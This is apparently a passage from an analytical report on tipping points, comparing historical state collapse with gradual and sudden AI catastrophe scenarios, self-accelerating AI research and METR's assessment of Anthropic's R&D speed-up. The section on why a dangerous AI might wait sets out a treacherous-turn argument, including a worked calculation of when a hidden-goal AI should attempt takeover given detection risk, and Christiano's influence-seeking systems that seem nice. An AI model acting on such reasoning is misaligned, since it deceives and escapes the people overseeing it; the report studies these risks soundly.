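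The databases also mix different kinds of endings. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), an entry can end with a full collapse, a coup that starts a new dynasty, or a change in political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire. The dates are rough expert opinion. Kemp left out 30 cases because their dates or their status as states were too unclear, including Rapa Nui and the Maya, two of the most popular examples of collapse. CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, has recorded a stricter version in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

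A lifespan of two centuries does not by itself show that a society fell apart, because conquest could also have ended it. In the computer model in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, later states last about 200 years, but only 30 per cent of states end in an internal crisis, and growing neighbours annex the rest. Nor is a risk of ending that rises with age evidence of a tipping point, since the survival analysis measures how often states end at a given age, not how fast they fell or whether the fall was self-reinforcing.

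### Kemp's theory of collapse

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) offers a general explanation of collapse. He calls states "Goliaths" because they are large, violent and easier to topple than they look. According to Smaje's summary in *Remember David* (2026), they grow where rulers can seize a resource such as grain, people cannot easily move away, and a few can monopolise the weapons. Kemp thinks the resulting inequality eventually makes them fragile.

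He also thinks that many people were better off after a collapse. Resilience cites a calculation that inequality in the late western Roman Empire had reached about three-quarters of its theoretical maximum, so peasants might not have regretted the end of Roman taxes. Ward-Perkins's missing roof tiles are evidence against too optimistic a view. The two claims are compatible if people paid less to their rulers and also had less to buy.

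Smaje admires Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* but objects that it treats rulers as little more than robbers and idealises hunter-gatherers. He doubts that grain matters as much as Kemp believes, since states can tax land or people without seeing the harvest. A reviewer quoted on Book Marks writes that the thesis "begins to fray badly" and that Kemp admits to guesswork in the early part.

The most serious difficulty may be linking the theory to the data. Penguin's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) advertises a database of more than 440 societal lifespans. When Kemp described the database in 2024, it did not yet record why each state ended or distinguish collapses from changes of ruler. Lifespans alone cannot show that inequality caused collapse, so that argument has to rest on his case studies, which readers can judge one at a time.

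### Why the past is a biased sample

Writers choose cases like Rome and Rapa Nui because something dramatic happened there, or seemed to. They rarely write books about a state that lost a third of its trade over two centuries and survived. A list of dramatic collapses therefore can't show how common they were, just as a list of ecological thresholds can't show how common those are. The surviving accounts are also slanted because, as *The People's History of Collapse* notes, they come mostly from the nobles and officials who had the most to lose.

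Historians probably undercount near misses, and nobody knows by how much, because a near miss may leave little evidence outside secret records. Soviet commanders kept quiet about the near-launch on the submarine B-59 until a journalist published the story in 1995, and it might easily have stayed secret for good, whereas an actual launch would have left plenty of evidence.

Earlier collapses were also regional. An otherwise hostile piece in Scoop quotes Kemp as saying so, and as adding that they were often beneficial, while a collapse today would be global. During the collapses in Britain and Italy after Rome, and even on Rapa Nui after 1862, people elsewhere still had food, tools and knowledge. We can learn from these cases how a society loses complex skills, or how a crisis develops faster than the people in charge can respond. Like the flash crash and the Iberian blackout, they are weak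 evidence about recovery if every region failed at once.

Extinction is missing from the record for a different reason, which is that an extinct civilisation has no historians. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 50 per cent chance of extinction and another 1,000 each faced a 1 per cent chance, about 500 of the first group and 990 of the second would survive. Historians in all 1,490 could truthfully write that their civilisation had never gone extinct. A historian who did not know which group she belonged to should think the safer one about twice as likely. The record gives her only this weak evidence about the risk her civilisation faced.

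## Would a catastrophe from AI come gradually or suddenly?

AI has not yet caused a society to collapse, so the debate relies on scenarios and arguments rather than historical cases like Rome or Rapa Nui. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the first, the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity. The usual illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers and factories to make more paperclips, and it gets rid of people because they might switch it off.

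Under the accumulative hypothesis, no single AI system has to be that powerful. Many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over the years, until a triggering event causes a sudden collapse from which people never recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. AI assistants run homes and cities, and fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design dangerous germs, and governments watch everyone. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer trust any source of information, governments can't organise a joint response, and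 regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The trigger in this scenario is larger than the "modest perturbation" that Kasirzadeh writes could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario can't show how much of the collapse was due to the preceding years of erosion.

### The accumulative argument, premise by premise

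The argument needs four premises:

- AI harms persist and interact.
- They weaken society's resilience faster than people repair it.
- Society reaches a state in which a moderate shock causes collapse.
- Nobody can undo the collapse.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the most detailed support for the claim that harms interact. A polycrisis is a set of harms that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. For example, hackers using AI might steal the knowledge needed to build new weapons, and people who feel shut out by rising inequality might be more willing to believe disinformation.

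Harms can also offset each other. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would then reduce other harms. He sets such cases aside to explore how things could go badly wrong, so his paper makes harmful interactions plausible but doesn't show that they would outweigh the helpful ones. Some harms also don't persist. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, but hospitals were working normally again within about a week.

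The second premise depends on what happens to society's ability to make repairs. Bales describes four ways AI could reduce this ability. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Constant emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in fixing it. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

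A made-up model shows why this matters so much. Let D be the damage a society is carrying, from 0 for none to 1 for total, and let a be the new damage that AI adds each year. If people repair a fixed share of the damage, then

dD/dt = a − 0.4D

and the damage settles at a/0.4. Raising a from 0.09 to 0.11 moves that level from 0.225 to 0.275, which is ordinary gradual degradation. But if damage also reduces the capacity for repair, as Bales suggests, the equation becomes

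dD/dt = a − 0.4D(1 − D)

Repair now reaches a maximum of 0.1 a year, when D is 0.5, and gets slower as the damage increases further.

| New damage per year | Level at which damage settles | Sudden extra damage that would cause collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.099 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | It never settles | None needed |

Kasirzadeh describes this situation, in which a society seems to cope while the shock needed to destroy it keeps getting smaller. It arises because the harm also damages the society's ability to make repairs. If that ability stays intact, a society can suffer the same yearly harm without having a tipping point.

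Damage could also prompt more effort to repair it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedbacks that make damage worse. He expects organised resistance, like that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, or the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He slightly overstates his case, because Kasirzadeh discusses society's capacity to correct itself, though mainly as something that weakens. Neither estimates which effect would be stronger, but in Arctic summer sea ice the processes that counteract change seem to be stronger than those that amplify it.

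Kasirzadeh does not say where the thresholds lie. In a footnote she suggests setting them using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and constant monitoring, but says that evaluating them is beyond the scope of her paper. It is also uncertain whether the thresholds exist. She draws on research into climate tipping points and on Buldyrev and colleagues' model of two networks that depend on each other. The abrupt collapse in that model depends on assumptions that real power grids may not meet.

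The fourth premise is the weakest. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is much more interconnected. Covid-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it is weak evidence of how long the collapse would last. In the made-up model, a society with D at 0.99 returns to 0.5 in less than twelve years if AI stops adding damage, because each repair makes the next one easier. A real recovery would be far slower, but only a society with no capacity left would never recover.

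Something would therefore have to stop the survivors from rebuilding. A war or an engineered disease might leave too few of them, or AI systems might remain in control after the collapse. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, which doesn't need the fourth premise and ends in a catastrophe that isn't existential. If each premise had an even chance of being true given the earlier ones, the probability would be about 6 per cent for the existential version and about 12 per cent for the weaker one.

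### Losing influence without a collapse

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no trigger, called gradual disempowerment. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers. As AI takes over more of this work, both kinds of influence could weaken.

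Strikes are a simple example. If people do 80 per cent of a country's work, the government has to listen when they strike, but if they do only 2 per cent, a strike is a minor inconvenience. Their share can fall from 80 to 2 per cent without anything breaking down, and the shops might be better stocked by the end.

Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. People with less money have less influence over politics, and a culture produced mostly by AI might persuade them that handing more decisions to AI is sensible. This is an amplifying feedback, but Kulveit and colleagues say only that the losses "may be mutually reinforcing", which doesn't establish how strong the feedback would be.

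*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment on a much smaller scale, in people's everyday use of chatbots. It asks whether a conversation leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgements that aren't really their own. Following a chatbot's advice doesn't in itself count as disempowerment, since the advice may be good. The study connects these cases to the larger worry through competition, since a person working with an AI might produce work that no longer reflects human values, but so quickly that people working alone can't compete. Even many such cases wouldn't show that society as a whole was losing control, because gradual disempowerment is a more permanent and structural condition.

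Kulveit and colleagues call the final loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but nobody knows at what point it becomes so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding such thresholds as a research priority and warns that each decrease in human control might be too subtle to notice before people have given up their authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that the loss becomes permanent once nobody can contest decisions. It describes how institutions come to treat human judgement as a slow, expensive step and remove it to save money, without anyone intending to take power from people.

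This criterion is useful because people can check it by asking whether a court can still overturn a decision made with AI and whether anyone would carry out the court's order. Once the answer is no, people could regain control only by using influence they have already lost. This could happen without a tipping point, since people's bargaining power might shrink steadily until none was left.

Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. The first is a similar process he calls "systemic control loss". In this scenario, companies and governments that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until AI makes most of the important decisions. The systems may serve narrow interests, or pursue things that are easy to measure, such as economic output, instead of human wellbeing. The second is extreme concentration of power, in which a few people or countries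 gain control through AI and use it to stay in power. Either outcome would be existential only if it persisted. The third is a takeover by AI itself, which would be more sudden.

### Would people notice and respond in time?

The most detailed criticism of gradual disempowerment is Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the convincing versions either depend on misalignment, meaning that AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, or end with a few people in power rather than no humans. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He did not calculate this figure, and he calls his notes "very rough".

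His economic argument is that if human labour becomes worthless, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems might earn wages too, but developers could make so many copies that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the machines. Governments could also tax them.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner may not be able to, and without wages everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Davidson replies that property already depends entirely on the state. This is true, but today's states also depend on their citizens' work, and that dependence would disappear.

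Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could drift into powerlessness, because they are few, would have truthful AI advisers, and would have every reason to cooperate. Defenders respond that people can keep formal authority while losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it.

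The British example also counts against a smooth decline, because a process that looks gradual over four centuries contained several sudden breaks. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after trying to rule against Parliament's wishes. Later monarchs gave up power more peacefully, perhaps because they remembered what had happened to Charles and James.

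The most important disagreement for policy is about timing. Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. By contrast, it may be too late to stop an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup by the time it becomes obvious. The argument for waiting is strong for the early stages of gradual disempowerment, when people can still reverse each step, but weaker for the later ones, because gradual disempowerment would take away people's ability to respond.

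People might also not want to know about the danger from AI. Davidson tries to make the strongest opposing case. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of firms adapt their models. Some users gain an advantage from AI systems that don't really serve human interests. They adopt beliefs that justify using these systems and choose AI advisers that play down the danger. More careful people refuse to use them, and their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected.

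Jedlička doubts the process would be so uniform. The European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, so AI is likely to spread at different speeds, and people may lose influence in some places but not in others. A country that kept control might then help the rest, much as France's working grid helped Spain. But countries that restrained AI might instead become too weak to resist those that didn't.

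He also thinks people's expectations could cause a sudden break. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. In the same way, fear of very powerful AI could cause unrest or a political revolt before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity" and leaves its outcome open. A revolt might stop the development of AI, or a government might crush the revolt and become harder to challenge for decades. So society might respond suddenly even if AI improves smoothly.

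### Why a dangerous AI might wait

A catastrophe from AI could come suddenly even if AI became dangerous gradually. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) focuses on systems that make and carry out plans, and that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. If such a system had aims that conflicted with ours, an early attempt to seize power would probably fail, and people would shut it down or retrain it. Good behaviour would earn it more trust and access, so it would do best to behave well until nobody could stop it. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) calls the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

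This argument predicts a long calm followed by an abrupt loss of control. It also implies that AI, unlike lakes and ocean currents, could conceal the warning signs. An AI system that understood how people were testing it might behave well because of the test, whereas a lake near its tipping point recovers slowly from a storm whether or not anyone is measuring it.

How long an AI system would wait before trying to seize control depends on the risk of waiting. A system might have a 10 per cent chance of success now, rising by 10 percentage points a year as people rely on it more. If the yearly chance that people discover its aims or replace it is 5 per cent, its best plan is to wait nine years, until an attempt would be certain to succeed. This gives it a 63 per cent chance of success overall. If the yearly chance of discovery or replacement is 30 per cent, its best plan is to act after two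 years, even though an attempt would still fail seven times out of ten. Its overall chance of success is then about 15 per cent.

Better detection would therefore reduce the danger and raise the chance of a failed attempt, which would serve as a warning. AI companies already replace their models often, which should also discourage a system from waiting unless it expects its successor to have the same aims. Less capable systems might also misjudge their chances and act too early. The argument is most convincing for a system that can plan far ahead, hide its aims and estimate its chances well, and a system with only some of these abilities might give itself away.

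People dispute whether AI will have such aims. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions. But he argues in his polycrisis paper that a takeover becomes more plausible in a society already in trouble. If AI runs most institutions, a system needs less skill to seize control, and a weakened society is less likely to recognise the danger or agree on a response. A catastrophe could therefore begin with gradual damage and end in a sudden takeover.

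The AI researcher Paul Christiano described such a sequence years before Kasirzadeh's paper, in *What failure looks like* (2019). It starts with a slow decline, which he calls "going out with a whimper". AI is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and less good at pursuing what those measures stand for. Police might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. People would fix some of these problems, but society would gradually become too complicated for them to understand. Many would vaguely sense that something was wrong, but there might never be a moment when everyone agreed.

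The decline can then end suddenly. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training, because doing what people want is a good way to gain influence. Choosing the systems that seem nicest wouldn't solve this, because seeming nice would then be the best way to gain influence. The systems would stay useful until so much depended on automation that people could not recover if many systems failed at once.

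At that point, the systems would have less reason to cooperate. Christiano expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would fail or stop obeying, and the disruption would push others into unfamiliar conditions, where they would fail too. The result might look like the flash crash or an ordinary infrastructure failure, except that people would be unable to remove the influence-seeking systems afterwards. This gives a reason why the survivors couldn't rebuild, which Kasirzadeh's fourth premise lacks.

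Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. The researcher Carl Shulman commented that Christiano's wording could lead readers to think no robot armies would be involved. If most armies consist of machines, whoever controls those machines can defeat any human resistance, so even a bloodless loss of control may still depend on force.

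Christiano expected some smaller failures along the way, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But he warned that if people became good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act. The essay gives no probabilities, and he wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe was bound to be unlikely. It does show how years of visible, gradual decline could be followed by a loss of control that takes days.

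A sudden catastrophe could interrupt a gradual one before it finishes. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, considers gradual disempowerment a major problem but notes that AI could go wrong in faster and more dramatic ways first.

### Three questions that "gradual or sudden" combines

The question of whether an AI catastrophe would be gradual may refer to how fast its cause builds up, how fast people lose control, or whether they can undo the loss. These can vary independently. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes could spread for years and then take control in a week. A coup carried out with AI could also take a week, but people might reverse it a year later.

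*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mixes up two risks under the heading of gradual loss of control. It defines the risk as small disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, which is the accumulative hypothesis. But its diagram shows gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live. Preparing for the first risk would mean protecting power grids and hospitals against shocks, which would do little for people facing the second, who need an income and political influence.

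| Account | How fast does the cause build? | How fast do people lose control? | Can they undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive hypothesis, as Kasirzadeh describes it | Not specified, since building the AI could take decades | Abruptly | No |
| Accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh | Over years, through many small harms | Suddenly, after a trigger | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradually | Gradually | Effectively not, past an unknown point |
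| Bales | Over years or decades, at a pace people can follow | Slowly, or suddenly in a takeover | Not if the new situation persists |
| Christiano | Usually over years | Slowly at first, then perhaps within days | No |
| Davidson | Gradually for disempowerment | Gradually, but faster in a takeover or coup | Probably, if the process is gradual and AI is not badly misaligned |
| Jedlička | At different speeds in different countries | Possibly through a sudden social upheaval | Open |

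Most of these authors agree that the cause could take years to build, though their agreement depends partly on their assumptions. Bales, for example, assumes that change will be slow enough for people to follow, and Christiano expected something closer to the traditional sudden takeover if AI progressed fast enough. If AI research began to accelerate itself, the years in most of these scenarios could shrink to months.

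The sharper disagreement is about whether people could undo the loss. Davidson expects people to correct these slow changes, while Kulveit and colleagues, who describe similar ones, fear that people won't be able to. The answer depends on whether people keep the practical means to overrule AI, such as courts that can reverse its decisions and officials who could do the work without it. Better forecasts of the speed of AI progress wouldn't settle that.

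## Does AI progress have a threshold beyond which it feeds itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone. They compare self-accelerating AI research to nuclear fission. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and each neutron may split another atom. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to the book, explains that adding a little uranium smoothly raises the average number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above one. Each atom still splits in the same way, but the reaction fades when the number is below one and grows when it is above one.

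This number works like the spreading ratio k in a cascade. At 0.99, a thousand neutrons fall to about 370 after 100 generations. At 1.01, they grow to about 2,700 after 100 generations and about 21 million after 1,000.

A ratio above one doesn't guarantee an explosion. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942 at a ratio of about 1.0006, and its output took roughly two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons appears seconds after the rest. That left plenty of time to put the control rods back in. Whether AI progress feeds itself is likewise a separate question from how fast it would do so.

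Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence has at least one such threshold because human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the moon. This is a single case, and they admit that nobody knows what made the difference. If it was language, the comparison may not apply to AI, since AI systems have had some knowledge of language and science from the start. They also say their main argument doesn't depend on a threshold, because AI that improved slowly would still surpass people eventually. A threshold would just leave people less time to react.

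Physicists can measure the neutron ratio, but it is less clear what to measure in AI. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system that jumps from a safe state to a catastrophic one when some driver passes a critical value. He suggests computing power, data and the strength of attacks on the system as possible drivers, but doesn't choose among them. His worked example doesn't produce the jump. It uses a landscape of the form x³ − αx, which has no valley when the driver α is negative. When α is positive, the landscape has one valley, which moves gradually away from x = 0 as α increases.

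### How AI research could feed itself

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, offer a more definite candidate for such a threshold. They consider AI systems that can do all the work of AI research, from choosing the questions to testing the finished system. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

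The outcome depends on a number called r. Each doubling of all the research effort ever spent yields r doublings of software quality, which here means roughly how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips. One doubling of quality therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. After each doubling, the AI researchers also work twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

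2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is below 1 when r is above 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

| r | Time compared with the previous doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 39 months | 14.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 7.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3 months | 16 days |

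The starting speed of AI progress can matter as much as whether it is past the threshold. At r = 1.2, progress feeds itself, but if the first doubling takes twelve months, the first ten still take more than six years. If the first took one month, all ten would take about six months.

If r stayed above 1, the formula would predict infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible because there must be some limit to how good software can get on a given chip. As software neared that limit, r would fall below 1 and progress would slow. Passing r = 1 on the way up would still be a tipping point in the full sense, since AI's own feedback would carry it from one level of ability to a much higher one. It wouldn't have to be a point of no return, because people could still switch off the computers if they noticed in time and agreed to do it.

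### How large is r?

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and if r is 3.6, it takes only 0.6 times as long. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58 per cent chance that it exceeds 1, which would make each doubling faster than the last. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20 per cent.

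The two papers don't provide independent evidence about r. Davidson and Houlden note that both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Such estimates come from past software research, in which people did the work and usually had more computing power every year. The model depends on the value of r for AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips, which nobody has observed.

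The main objection is that research also needs experiments, which require computing power. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling the AI labour on a fixed number of chips then makes effort only 1.41 times as large, and the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1/2). Under this assumption, progress feeds itself only if r is above 2. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last.

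Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing that experiments and training runs need in the past. If every doubling of software quality also halved the computing an experiment needs, the threshold would return to 1. I think the main disagreement is whether researchers can keep learning what they need about large models from experiments that use little computing. The reply works only if they can, and past progress doesn't guarantee that.

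Training time is another possible bottleneck, since building a new model from scratch takes months. A minimum of three months per doubling would hardly matter in the slow case above, where r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year. Progress would reach that limit only after twelve doublings, when the software was already about 4,000 times better. If doublings would otherwise take a month from the start, the limit would apply immediately.

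### The doubled pace at Anthropic

The best current measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews.

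The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

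METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80 per cent figure.

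One threshold in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) concerns this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

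On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner defends relying on expectations, arguing that test scores lag behind the research that produces them. By 2 November, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had once recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

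The observed speed-up figures had been close to two for some time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's models of mid-July could plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. The uncertainty ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

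### Why doubling does not settle the question

Feedback from AI can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to cause runaway growth. Suppose that growth in staff and computing would by itself double software quality once a year, and that each doubling helps researchers enough to produce another half a doubling. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 doublings a year. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and stays at that speed.

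This fits an r on either side of 1. Half an extra doubling requires each doubling of quality to add 0.42 doublings of research effort if r = 1.2, or 0.71 if r = 0.7. METR's figure doesn't rule out either case. If AI took over the rest of the research, progress would level off at 3.3 times the original pace with r = 0.7, as long as computing power kept growing as before, but would keep accelerating with r = 1.2.

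Even a further rise in Anthropic's pace would be ambiguous for a while, because the pace would also rise from 2 towards 3.3 in the harmless case. The clearest test would be to hold computing power constant once AI did nearly all the research and see whether each doubling came sooner than the last, but a warning that late might be of little use.

The doubled pace suggests that AI is already helping a great deal. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total pace. If labour and experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner,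 so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as fast.

Some Anthropic staff put the figure as high as twelve in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. Assuming the new code is as good as the old, he found that a researcher's output more than doubled in all of his models. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

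Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The doubled pace can't show whether the acceleration compounds.

The doubling also has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief comments, the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's trend shows a similar single doubling in late 2025. The industry as a whole has not sped up twice, and Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from the training method behind reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

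Other evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently driven by reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will fade in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, was at first a small part of companies' budgets, so they could quickly multiply their spending on it, but they can't keep doing that once it is a large part.

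However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts METR's conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR may well have good reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, but the public evidence is compatible with any of three explanations: a self-feeding process, a weaker feedback, or a one-time gain from a new method.

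### Sudden abilities from smooth progress

A smooth improvement can look like a jump even without feedback. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. At p = 0.8 that is 11 per cent, and at p = 0.98 it is 82 per cent. Someone who only checks the final answers would see the model go from nearly useless to fairly reliable. On a task with a hundred steps, a model with p = 0.98 would still fail 87 per cent of the time, so the apparent jump would come later.

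Researchers first argued about such jumps under the name "emergent abilities". Jason Wei and colleagues used the term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For example, models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic over a wide range of sizes, until GPT-3's scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

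Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. A test that accepts only a perfect answer gives no credit for four correct digits out of five. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they found in a large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

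The jumps can still be harmful. A cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if any of them fails, so its victims should care about the all-or-nothing score. A company would see the danger coming if it tracked the success of individual steps, but might not if it only counted completed attacks.

Random variation between training runs can also produce jumps. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of model many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the models split into a cluster that succeeded and a cluster that failed. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough. The runs of the GISS climate model split in a similar way.

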